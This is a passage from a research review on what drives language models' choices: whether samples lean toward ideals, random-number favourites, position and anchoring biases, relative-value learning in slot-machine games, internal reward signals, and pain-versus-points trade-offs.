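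### Do models and people share ideals?

Sivaprasad and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between the normalised alphas of GPT-4 and people across the 40 quantities from the human study. They conclude that models lean towards ideals much as people do, but that the ideals often differ and their direction often clashes with human judgement.

The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because it is based on the "first number" answers. If the model answers about 3 whatever the topic, its alphas depend on where 3 falls relative to each average, and there's no reason to expect them to match anyone's. Sleep gets a normalised alpha of −9 because 3 hours is far below the average of 7.5 and the ideal is only half an hour above that average, so the value isn't evidence of a bias towards too little sleep. Extreme values like this also have a large effect on any correlation across 40 points.

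Comparing the ideals directly is more informative. In the temperature-zero answers, GPT-4's ideal differs from its average for 33 quantities, and for 30 of them it differs in the same direction as people's ideal. The three exceptions are coffee, laundry and servings of carbohydrates. The last looks like a mix-up of units, because the model gave 3.5 servings as the average and 130 as the ideal, and 130 is a common recommendation for grams of carbohydrate. So for these quantities, the model and the people who answered mostly agree about whether more or less would be better.

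GPT-4 and people differ in how far the ideal lies from the average. GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 40 quantities, while people's ideal was zero only for the number of times someone cheats on a partner. For the percentage of high school students who drink underage, people's ideal was 13.71% and the model's was zero. Part of this difference comes from averaging, because the human figure is a mean over many people and a single answer above zero keeps it above zero. Perhaps most people also said zero and a minority with more relaxed views raised the mean.

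Agreement on direction for the 40 quantities may not extend to all 500. The 40 are mostly things that nearly everyone wants more of, such as exercise, or less of, such as bullying. But some of the 500, such as the percentage of urban residents who own pets, have no obvious ideal. A model will still give an ideal value for these when asked, and it could easily differ from a given reader's.

### Recovery times

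Sivaprasad and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a medical example that had already appeared in a 2024 workshop paper (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, in *LLM Sample*). GPT-4 received lists of symptoms, such as fever, cough, sore throat and muscle aches, and gave an average, an ideal and a sample recovery time for each list.

The sample was on the ideal side for 26 of 35 lists, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The researchers warn that a system built on such samples would tend to send patients home too early.

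The danger looks smaller in the individual answers, each averaged over 100 runs. The paper's appendix prints 34 lists, one of them twice, and gives the times without a unit. The sample is on the ideal side of the reported average for 25 lists, equals it for 6 and is on the other side for 3. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the shifts are small. Across all 34 lists, the samples average 5.6 and the reported averages 5.9, a difference of about 5%.

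Rounding may account for many of these shifts. Of the 34 averages, 27 end in exactly .5, even after 100 runs. For a list that includes chest pain and a heart attack, the average is 12.5 and both the ideal and the sample are 12. The model may give the midpoint of a range when asked for an average and a whole number otherwise. If it rounds both the ideal and the sample down, the sample falls on the ideal's side of the average without the ideal having influenced it.

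Excluding shifts of half a unit or less and counting the repeated list once leaves eight shifts towards the ideal and two away from it. Most are still in the predicted direction, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The exclusion may also remove some genuine small shifts, so the case study is better described as weak evidence than as no evidence.

Some of the clearer examples do look like value bias:

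| Symptoms | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful urination, discharge, pelvic pain | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fever, chills, shortness of breath, skin sores | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Muscle stiffness and spasms, difficulty swallowing, fever | 6.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Increased thirst, frequent urination, fatigue, blurred vision | 9.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The last row has the largest shift in the set, and it is in the wrong direction. Its symptoms suggest diabetes, which most patients manage for life, so a "recovery time" makes little sense. The same is true of the symptom lists that suggest Parkinson's disease and osteoporosis, for which GPT-4 also gave samples of about 12.

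For four lists, the model's ideal was longer than its average, and so was its sample. This fits the theory but not the warning about early discharge, which assumes that samples are shorter than the average. More importantly, the study compares the model's samples with the model's own averages. A hospital would need patient records to know which of the two is closer to its patients' recovery times.

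### Typical teachers and ideal grandmothers

Before the stagnar experiment, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. For television, the estimated average was 4 hours a day, the ideal was 2.34 and the "normal" amount was 3.03. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. Some of the exceptions persisted in a repeat study, and Bear and Knobe suggested that beliefs about the median or the most common amount might be involved. The skew objection is based on the same possibility.

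They then tested examples of categories instead of quantities. People read 48 short descriptions, including six high-school teachers, six dogs and six grandmothers. Some rated how average each example was, and some how ideal. Others rated whether it was a good, paradigmatic or prototypical example, and the researchers combined these three ratings into one prototypicality score. Averageness and idealness both predicted that score, with coefficients of 0.52 and 0.39. For example, people considered a sweeter grandmother more prototypical than the most average one, who enjoys baking but is occasionally grumpy.

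Sivaprasad and colleagues gave the same 48 descriptions to GPT-4. Two were excluded because the model rated them equally average and ideal. For 39 of the other 46, the prototype score was on the ideal side of the average score (p < 0.001). The two scores were equal for five of the remaining seven, and the prototype score was on the opposite side for two. GPT-4's ratings of the grandmothers also matched people's. It gave the occasionally grumpy one 6.5 for averageness and 6.5 as a prototype, and the sweeter one 5.5 and 6.83.

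Prototype scores are sometimes much closer to the ideal than to the average. A two-month tour of Europe with a private limousine and a new cuisine every night scored 0 as an average vacation, 7 as an ideal one and 6.33 as a prototype.

One of the three ratings is for whether the description is a "good example", which could invite a judgement of quality. With only the "prototypical" rating, leaving out "good example" and "paradigmatic", 31 of the 46 descriptions are still on the ideal side, 13 match the average score and 2 are on the opposite side. The effect is weaker but doesn't depend on the word "good".

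The comparison with people is also more reliable here than for the quantities, because the model was clearly responding to the descriptions. GPT-4's normalised shifts correlated with people's at 0.33, and Sivaprasad and colleagues report opposite signs in only two cases.

Rating a description is a different task from picking a number, so these results aren't direct evidence of value bias in sampling, but they do suggest one way it could happen. If a model asked for a sample produces something it would rate as a good example of the category, and those ratings favour the ideal, the sample will lean towards the ideal too. Testing this would require ratings and samples for the same items. For example, one could ask a model how prototypical 2, 2.5 and 3.5 hours of television are and check whether the ratings predict its samples better than its average does.

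## Favourite numbers, anchors and answer positions

A language model can repeatedly choose one option even when no option is better than the others. Such favourites can come from quirks of training, an irrelevant number in the prompt or the order of the options, and they can look just like value bias in a count of answers.

### Random numbers

The simplest case is asking a model for a random number. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this with 18 families of open models, using ranges from 1–5 up to 1–100. Ansari computed the probability of each number directly rather than sampling answers, multiplying the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the answer stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of 1 would include every answer that begins with a 1, such as 17.

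A model with no favourites would give each number from 1 to 30 a probability of 3.3%. Several base models came close to this, but many of their instruction-tuned versions put nearly everything on one number:

| Model | Base model's favourite | Tuned model's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 (6%) | 17 (100%) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30 (7%) | 15 (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 (7%) | 17 (98%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 (18%) | 15 (99%) |

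In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model spread its choices less evenly than the base model. But tuning didn't favour one particular number, since the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Tuned models agreed with each other more on short ranges, where they usually favoured 3 for 1–5 and 7 for 1–10. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) had already counted sampled answers and found a strong preference for 7. GPT-4's answers near 3 for everyday quantities may be a similar default.

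Tuning can therefore make a model's picks more concentrated even when there is no obvious ideal. This adds to the doubt about whether ideals affected the tuned Llama 3 more than its base version.

Tuned models also avoid the ends of the range and round numbers. They gave multiples of 10 at most 12% of their fair share, while base models treated them much like other numbers. People have favourites too. Ansari cites a study by Kubovy and Psotka. In that study and three earlier ones combined, 28% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous.

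If models do something similar, random numbers have some value attached. The number 17 is no better than 20, but it may be a better example of a random number, much as a sweeter grandmother was a better example of a grandmother. One could test this by asking models which answer would be ideal, but Ansari measured only what they picked.

### A neuron that changes 17 to 15

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, looked for the source of such a preference in Qwen3-4B and found one neuron, in the MLP at layer 29 of 36, with a large effect on the choice. When they set it to zero and asked for a number from 1 to 40, in wordings they hadn't used to find the neuron, the share of answers equal to 17 rose from 2% to 77%.

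They also traced how a smaller edit changed an answer. For one prompt, raising the neuron's activation just before the network answered changed its answer from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with the token "1", and the edit ended before the network processed that token. The text was therefore identical in both runs when the network chose the second digit, so only the KV cache could carry the difference. Swapping the cached entries for layers 32 and 33 moved the margin between "7" and "5" by about 68% as much as the edit did. Restoring the output of one attention head in layer 33 undid about 36% of the edit's effect, and the size of that head's effect depended on the MLPs in the last two layers.

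Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which an edit had changed the most likely answer. The model was nearly undecided between 17 and 15, with a margin of 0.39, while the margin in every other prompt was at least 3. On a second prompt, where the margin was large, the same neuron and head still moved the margin, but the answer stayed at 17.

The task gave the model no reason to treat 17 as better than 15, yet editing one neuron shifted its choice smoothly and traceably. A smooth effect on a choice is therefore not evidence of value by itself. Huang and Liu leave open where the original preference for 17 comes from.

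Their figures also show that a margin can mislead, because it can rise while the option's probability falls. The edit lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49% as 15 gained, but it raised the margin of 17 over 23 by 0.40 because 23 lost proportionally more than 17 did.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model's samples can also differ from its reported average because models are poor at sampling. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described situations with a known distribution, such as exam scores that follow a bell curve, and asked models to generate values and name the distribution. It concluded that the models understood the distributions but struggled to sample from them. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5 wrote 100 values at once for each of five distributions. On average, its values failed a standard test of fit for all five, even when the prompt asked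 it to name the distribution as well.

In another task, models wrote out whether a social media user would like each post in a series, and the share of likes didn't match the share they reported. The task has no ideal number of likes, so a model's samples can differ from its stated figure even when no ideal is involved. Asking for Python code that draws the values worked better when the distribution had a simple formula. All these models are now old, and the study tested only their outputs.

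Poor sampling could produce errors in either direction, while value bias predicts errors towards the ideal. The direction of an error is therefore better evidence of value bias than the error's existence, unless poor sampling would also tend to err towards the ideal.

### Blue

Colours are a harder case, because a preference for a colour may well reflect something like approval. In a study posted on the research archive Zenodo, Bajaj ran 4,000 trials in which ten models, half from US and half from Chinese developers, each picked one of ten colours. Half the trials gave the options as hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours (#0000FF is pure blue), and models picked blue in 67.2% of these trials. When the options were colour names instead, models picked blue 91.8% of the time and never picked six of the ten colours.

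If models picked blue only because its hex codes are common in web pages, colour names should have weakened the preference, but they did not. Bajaj concludes that the preference depends on meaning, and suggests that models learned it from text that associates some colours with pleasant things.

However, the experiment can't separate a pleasant association from a frequent one. "Blue" may also be the most common answer to questions about colour in the training text, in which case the preference would be descriptive. Names are probably easier for a model to interpret than codes, so the same preference might show up more clearly with names. To attribute the choice to value, researchers would need the models' own ratings of the colours and a measure of how often each name appears in similar contexts.

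People also like blue, but less uniformly than the models do. A commenter on the forum post *favorite colors of some llms* cites two surveys that put blue at about 30%, but calls them dubious. The models didn't follow an obvious cultural association, since Chinese models prompted in Chinese picked red only 3.85% of the time.

Many arbitrary favourites differ between models. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies which of 94 models gave a set of one-word answers on subjects such as birds, reptiles and desserts. Ten well-chosen questions gave about 80% accuracy, and 25 gave at least 96%. A model's consistent pick may therefore be peculiar to that model, which makes it poor evidence of a general idea of what is good.

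### Letters and positions

When a prompt lists the options, their letters and order affect the model's choice. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) documented this in 20 models. On questions whose correct answers were split equally among A, B, C and D, Meta's early Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

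A model that chooses option A too often might favour the letter A or the first place in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, and by removing them. For GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, the standard deviation in accuracy across the correct answer's letters was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters reduced this only to 5.1, but removing them reduced it to 1.0, so most of the bias came from the letters. Several other models still showed considerable bias without the letters.

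Recent studies also find strong position effects. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models given 160 options picked mainly from the early part of the list, and the trends were similar when the numbering ran backwards. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

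Asking in both orders cancels a constant bias. Let *d* be the model's real preference for option X over option Y, as a logit margin, and let *b* be the advantage of being option A. Then:

margin for X when X is A = d + b

margin for X when X is B = d − b

average of the two = d

If *d* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the margins are 1.5 and −0.5, so the model picks X 82% of the time in one order and 38% in the other. Averaging the two margins gives the true preference, 0.5, which corresponds to picking X 62% of the time.

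Averaging the percentages gives 60%, which is close, but this average understates the preference more as the bias grows. With a preference of 1 and a bias of 5, the model picks X 99.8% of the time when X is A and 1.8% when X is B. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference, although the average margin still equals the preference of 1.

With four options, reversing the order once cancels position bias only if the combined bias toward positions A and D equals that toward B and C, because the first option swaps with the last and the second with the third. Rotating the list so that every option occupies every position once removes this problem. Both methods assume that the bias doesn't depend on what the options are.

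Order matters most when a model is unsure. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models and model versions on 12 benchmarks and found that answers changed with the order mainly when the top two options had similar probabilities. Preference experiments are especially exposed to this effect because their options are often all acceptable. In the study, combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the order-dependent answers, but partly by making models choose the same wrong option each time.

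Evidence about where this bias arises in the network comes from different kinds of model. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced a preference for "A" in the old GPT-2 models to a few attention heads near the final layers, which attended more to the letter A than to the correct letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that a small set of specialised components selects and promotes the answer letter, so bias could plausibly enter at this step, after the network has compared the contents of the options.

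*One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers during preference training, and removed directions that represent the position of the chosen answer. On multiple-choice maths questions, this cut the spread in accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points in one model and from 7.8 to 6.4 in another, but made no difference in a third model. Part of the effect may come from the architecture. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives a built-in preference for some positions from the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones, the way layers add to the residual stream, and how the network encodes position.

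### Anchors

An irrelevant number in a prompt can pull an estimate towards itself, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into choices among nine numbers. A sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained a low number, a high number or, in the control, a string of X's of the same token length. In one example, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49.

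All four models' answers moved towards the anchors. Those of the tuned Qwen2.5-7B moved most, by 14% of the option range when the anchor was low and 20% when it was high, while those of the base Llama 3.1 8B moved by about 4%. The tuned Qwen model's answers moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

To trace this effect through the network, Owusu and colleagues measured the margin of the correct answer over the anchor. They estimated how much each connection between two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP, contributed to the change in that margin. They then kept the top-ranked connections at their values from the control prompt and gave everything else its values from the anchored prompt. If the kept connections carry the effect, the margin should return to its control level. Sets of connections restored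 it much better than equally selective sets of whole heads and MLPs, which suggests that anchoring depends on particular pathways rather than on a few biased components.

Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Base and tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many, about 65%, but their sets were less interchangeable. In base Qwen with low anchors, the top 5% of connections found in that model restored 92% of the change in margin, while the set found in tuned Qwen restored only 29%. Sets transferred better between versions with high anchors. Researchers who locate a preference in a tuned model therefore need to check the base model before concluding that the same mechanism existed before tuning.

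Anchoring could look like value bias if a model gave its ideal and its sample in the same conversation. If it had just answered that 1 hour of television is ideal, it might give a low sample only because the number 1 is in the context. Using separate conversations, as in the television example, avoids this. Owusu and colleagues studied only listed answers and caution that open-ended estimates may work differently.

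### Word order

Frequency can also be detected inside networks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied phrases such as "men and women", where both orders are grammatical but one is more common. They counted both orders of 75 pairs in eight languages in large collections of web text, then compared the counts with the probabilities that six open models gave each order. The models usually preferred the more common order, but the strength of their preference matched the counts less well.

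Yang and colleagues then trained a probe on Qwen3-4B to predict how lopsided the counts were, regardless of which order was more common. At layer 14, its predictions for new pairs had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual imbalance. A version that used only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in each activation still reached 0.52.

Steering along the probe's direction flattened the model's preferences, lowering the probability of favoured orders and raising that of unpopular ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the signal influences the choice. But if the direction represents strength of preference, steering one way should strengthen preferences and steering the other way should weaken them. Their curves flatten most under large positive steering, yet in their "men and women" example negative steering weakens the preference too. Any large disturbance could make a model less decided, so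 the steering result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length.

The probe is relevant to value even if the steering is inconclusive. If phrases about good things also tend to be more common, a probe meant to detect good options may partly detect how common a phrase is.

### Controls for an experiment on value

Before crediting a preference to value, an experiment needs to rule out these alternatives:

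- Show each option in every position and under every label equally often, and record margins as well as choices. When many options meet in pairs, the model that fits their utilities can include a separate term for order, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) describes.
- Measure which options the model treats as better in a separate conversation, so that its stated ideal can't act as an anchor.
- Measure the most common amount as well as the average, and include cases where the ideal lies on the other side of the average from the most common amount.
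- Swap which option is good while keeping the same numbers or words. A model that still picks 7 is following a favourite number.
- Replace the information about worth with neutral information of the same length and detail, like the altitude labels in the flubbing study.
- Repeat the test with several wordings and, for listed choices, several numbers of options.
- Try any supposed "goodness" direction on arbitrary choices, such as 17 against 15, and push it both ways. If it moves those choices as much as choices between good and bad options, it isn't specific to worth.

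## Betting games in which options are valued relative to each other

In betting games, the model responds to how good an option is, but judges this partly by how well the option did against whatever it was paired with earlier. This makes the bias less clear-cut than favourite numbers and position effects, which have nothing to do with an option's worth.

Psychologists call these games bandit tasks, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In each round, the player chooses between machines with unknown payoffs and sees what the chosen one pays. The player tries to win as much as possible over all the rounds. In the studies below, the player also sees what the machine it didn't choose would have paid.

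Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between machine P, which pays about $15, and machine Q, which pays about $18. In other rounds, the choice is between R, which pays about $21, and S, which pays about $24. The player learns to pick Q over P and S over R. In a transfer test, the player then chooses between new pairs without seeing any more payoffs. Between Q and R, the right choice is R, which pays $3 more. But a player who has learned only which machine usually wins in each original pair will choose Q, because Q usually beat P and R usually lost to S. People often make this mistake.

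### Slot machines with a written record

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave this game to language models. Eight machines, with average payoffs from $15 to $36 in steps of $3, formed four fixed pairs. Each pair came up five times. Every prompt listed all the payoffs so far, so the task required no memory. The transfer test then offered all 28 possible pairs. The researchers ran the whole game 30 times per model.

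They dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which hadn't learned even the original pairs well. For the other two models, the table shows how often the model chose the richer machine when the poorer one had been the better of its pair:

| Model and prompt | $18 or $21 | $18 or $27 | $18 or $33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain record | 17% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, comparisons spelled out | 3% | 31% | 63% |
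| GPT-4 Turbo, payoffs estimated first | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain record | 50% | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B, comparisons spelled out | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B, payoffs estimated first | 80% | 100% | 97% |

With the plain record, GPT-4 Turbo chose the $18 machine over the $21 machine in 83% of runs. This is a real preference, because a model that couldn't tell the two apart would choose each about half the time. Llama 2 chose the $18 machine in 50% of runs, which could mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

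In the second version of the prompt, each line of the record also showed how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. This added no new information, but Llama 2 then chose $18 over $33 in 24 of 30 runs. Hayes and colleagues tried the reverse too, listing each payoff on its own line without numbering the rounds. GPT-4 Turbo then chose the higher-paying machine at least 80% of the time, even when the gap was $3, while Llama 2's choices hardly changed.

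### Estimating payoffs first

The bias nearly disappeared when the prompt asked the model to estimate each machine's payoff in dollars before choosing. After a prompt to rate from 1 to 7 how positive it felt about each machine instead, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the higher-paying machine in only 20% to 30% of runs when the payoffs differed by $3. The ratings followed relative value, with higher scores for machines that had been the better of their pair.

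The plain prompt told the model not to explain its reasoning, so it had to choose without written working. An estimate puts two dollar figures in the text right before the choice, so the network only has to compare them. Models that reason in writing before they answer may therefore show much less of this bias, but these experiments, from late 2023 and early 2024, didn't test any such models.

### Five games and a perfect player

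The same researchers extended the work to five games and four instruction-tuned models in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), later published in a journal as *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025). Across 1,200 runs, the models chose the option with the higher relative value 82.9% of the time when the prompt spelled out comparisons and 69.8% of the time when it didn't.

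The option with higher relative value often also has the higher payoff, so these rates should be compared with a perfect player's. Averaged over the five games, the perfect player's rate is 0.694, almost the same as the models' rate with the plain prompt. This average hides some bias because it includes a game in which relative value and payoff never conflict. A model can't show the bias in that game, and mistakes can only lower its rate. Without that game, the perfect player's rate is 0.625, and the models' rates are 0.67 with the plain prompt and 0.80 with comparisons. The bias was significant in two games with the plain prompt and in four with comparisons.

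Carelessness can't explain these results. A model that guessed would choose the option with higher relative value half the time, and a perfect player chooses it at least that often in every game.

Knowing which machine usually wins helps as long as the pairs stay the same. Stating the comparisons explicitly raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%.

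One game offered a choice between a machine that paid $27 four times in five and $12 otherwise, and a machine that always paid $26. The steady machine paid $2 more on average, but it paid less than the other in four rounds out of five. The models tended to prefer the option that paid more in most rounds of this game, as people do, so Hayes and colleagues defined relative value by how often an option paid more than the alternative.

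GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest bias of the four models, although it was the most accurate in the transfer test. In a version with only two pairs, it chose $21 over $18 in one of 57 runs.

### A learning formula

To describe the choices, Hayes and colleagues fitted a simple learning model. It first turns each payoff into a subjective value *v*:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute and relative values both run from 0 to 1. The absolute value is the payoff's place in the range of all payoffs so far. The relative value is its place among the payoffs in the same round, so in a pair the better machine gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. The weight ω (omega) sets how much the relative value counts.

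The model keeps an expectation *Q* for each machine and moves it towards *v* after every round:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (v − old Q)

The difference between *v* and the old *Q* is the prediction error. A softmax then turns the expectations into choice probabilities, with a bonus for the option listed first.

The slot machines show what ω does. Ignoring the random variation, payoffs run from $15 to $36, so the $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21, or 0.14, and the $21 machine 0.29. Their relative values are 1 and 0. The fitted ω averaged 0.109 with the plain prompt and 0.257 with comparisons, which gives:

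| ω | Value of the $18 machine | Value of the $21 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.109 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.257 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The two machines tie when ω, the weight on comparisons, is 0.125, so a small weight can reverse a $3 gap. Reversing the $15 gap between $18 and $33 takes an ω above 0.42. Three of the four models preferred $18 to $33 when the prompt spelled out comparisons, so either their ω was much higher than average in this game or another part of the formula contributed.

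The learning rate might explain the bias. The formula fitted best with a higher rate for outcomes that confirmed the model's choice (about 0.5) than for outcomes that contradicted it (below 0.2). A version with these two rates and no relative value reproduced some of the bias and was sufficient for one of the five games. In the other four, versions with relative value usually fitted better.

A good fit doesn't mean that the network works this way. The network processes the whole record again before each choice and carries no expectation over from one round to the next. *Q* is a number inferred from behaviour, like the utilities that researchers fit to pairwise choices.

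### Why this is not a shift towards an ideal

Value bias moves a model's choice towards the ideal when the model wasn't asked for the ideal. In the slot-machine game, the model is asked for the option that pays most, and valuing options relative to each other leads it away from that option. The game also has no typical option, so alpha can't be calculated.

Whether GPT-4 Turbo chooses the machine it treats as better depends on how it is asked to rate them. Its dollar estimates favor the $21 machine, but when unaided it chooses the $18 machine. Its feelings ratings are consistent with that choice.

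The main lesson for research on value bias is that a model's rating of an option can depend on which options appeared with it earlier, so the separate conversations used to guard against anchoring are useful here too.

### The final layer of a base model

Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a base model from Google. A perfect player would choose the option with higher relative value 62.5% of the time. With the plain prompt, Gemma chose it 61% of the time and showed no bias, but it barely learned the game. When the prompt spelled out comparisons, Gemma chose it 91% of the time. The bias therefore doesn't require preference training, at least with that kind of prompt.

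The researchers then recorded the final layer's 3,072 activations at the last token before the choice, over 2,800 choices. For each activation, a regression tested whether it followed the difference between the two machines in absolute value, in relative value or in both:

| Prompt | Activations that followed absolute value | Activations that followed relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 3% |
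| Comparisons spelled out | 2% | 72% |

This is weak evidence about where the bias arises, even though the contrast is large and the threshold for significance was very strict. The activations come from the final layer at the last token, just before the network outputs its choice, so an activation that meant "pick the first machine listed" would also follow relative value whenever the choices do. The comparison prompt also gives relative value in words, so the network needs only to detect which machine has "more" beside it. The researchers looked at one layer of one small model and didn't change any activations, so the result can't show that the choice depended on these signals.

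### Uncertainty in early layers, value in late ones

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared layers in a different game, *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. A good player considers how rarely they have tried an element, which is its uncertainty, and how many discoveries it could lead to, which the paper calls empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

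In 500 turns, people discovered 42 elements on average and Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25. Llama's choices depended on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment. To see whether the network represented empowerment, Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express activations as a set of features, few of them active at once. They then looked for the feature that best matched each quantity:

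| Quantity | Layer with the best match (of 80) | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | 1 | regression weight 1.08 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | correlation 0.73 |
| Empowerment | 72 | correlation 0.55 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has processed the value of new options. Their ablation is evidence against the strong version of this claim, in which layer 1 settles the choice. When they switched off the empowerment feature at layer 72, the model's choices depended on empowerment even less than before. This change would have had no effect if the choice had already been settled. A feature in layer 1 could also predict choices by identifying the element, if the model keeps returning to the same few elements. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most moves invalid, so that test provides little evidence about strategy.

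The order of the layers may still matter. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177 elements, and the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. When a model writes out its reasoning, the results of its late layers become text that its earliest layers can use on the next run. Estimating payoffs in dollars may have helped the slot-machine players in the same way.

### Signals of reward and success

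The best causal evidence for a reward signal comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. Llama 3 70B played a game with two choices in a row, in which only the second earned a reward. Learning it requires a prediction error that looks ahead:

error = reward + discount × value of the best next choice − value expected

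An autoencoder feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Switching it off made the model play significantly worse and less like a learner of this kind. Switching off the layer's worst-matching feature did not make the model play less like such a learner.

However, prediction errors don't always concern value. Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when Llama learned which item tends to follow which in a sequence without rewards. Reward signals can also appear in attention. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) found heads in Qwen3-32B that attend more to earlier answers with high scores in the prompt, and others that attend more to those with low scores.

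Studies from 2026 mostly use "value" to mean the chance that the model will succeed at its current task. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict this chance and found that the probe needed less than 1% of the activations in a layer. Setting the top 1% to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0% but hardly changed its accuracy on factual questions. Setting the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero caused no such drop in maths accuracy.

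This suggests the model relies on the signal, but Xu and colleagues caution that the chosen activations may overlap with unusually large ones, whose removal could do general damage. Maths answers are also long, so small errors can build up more than in a short factual answer. The signal isn't very informative before the model starts to answer. It ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time, compared with 62% for question length alone. Such predictions can still be useful in training, where *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses them to estimate expected reward with little compute.

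In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) come closest to testing whether a signal of this kind determines which option a model picks. They used conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the assistant knows the rule, its expected success jumps at the point in each paragraph where it satisfies the rule. They subtracted the average activations before that point from those after it to get a value direction in Qwen3-8B. On maths problems, the model backtracked less when steered towards high value and more when steered towards low value.

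The researchers then used DPO, a form of preference training, to make 50 copies of the model each prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest reading along the direction in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% afterwards. This increase appeared only at the word's position in the assistant's answer, not in the user's list of options. Raising an option's reading in that list also didn't make the assistant pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as representing the assistant's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable a word is.

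## Points traded against pain and pleasure

Pain and pleasure are a more direct test than slot machines of whether a model's choice depends on how good an option is. A payoff of $18 is good or bad only in comparison with other payoffs, but people almost always write about pain as bad. In the experiments below, models choose one of three listed digits. Some experiments record only which digit the models pick, and others look inside one network for the cause.

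### One point for a better feeling

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and maximise their points, with each digit worth that many points. In the pain version, they also told the models that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, and in the pleasure version, that picking 2 would bring a momentary feeling of pleasure. Avoiding the pain or getting the pleasure means scoring 2 points instead of 3, and there is never a reason to pick 1.

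The prompt gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or as a phrase, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pleasure, "exhilarating"). The researchers ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned no feelings, all nine models picked 3 every time. With numbers for intensity, they picked 3 this often:

| Model | Pain 1 | Pain 3 | Pain 5 | Pain 10 | Pleasure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
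| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 30% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 98% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

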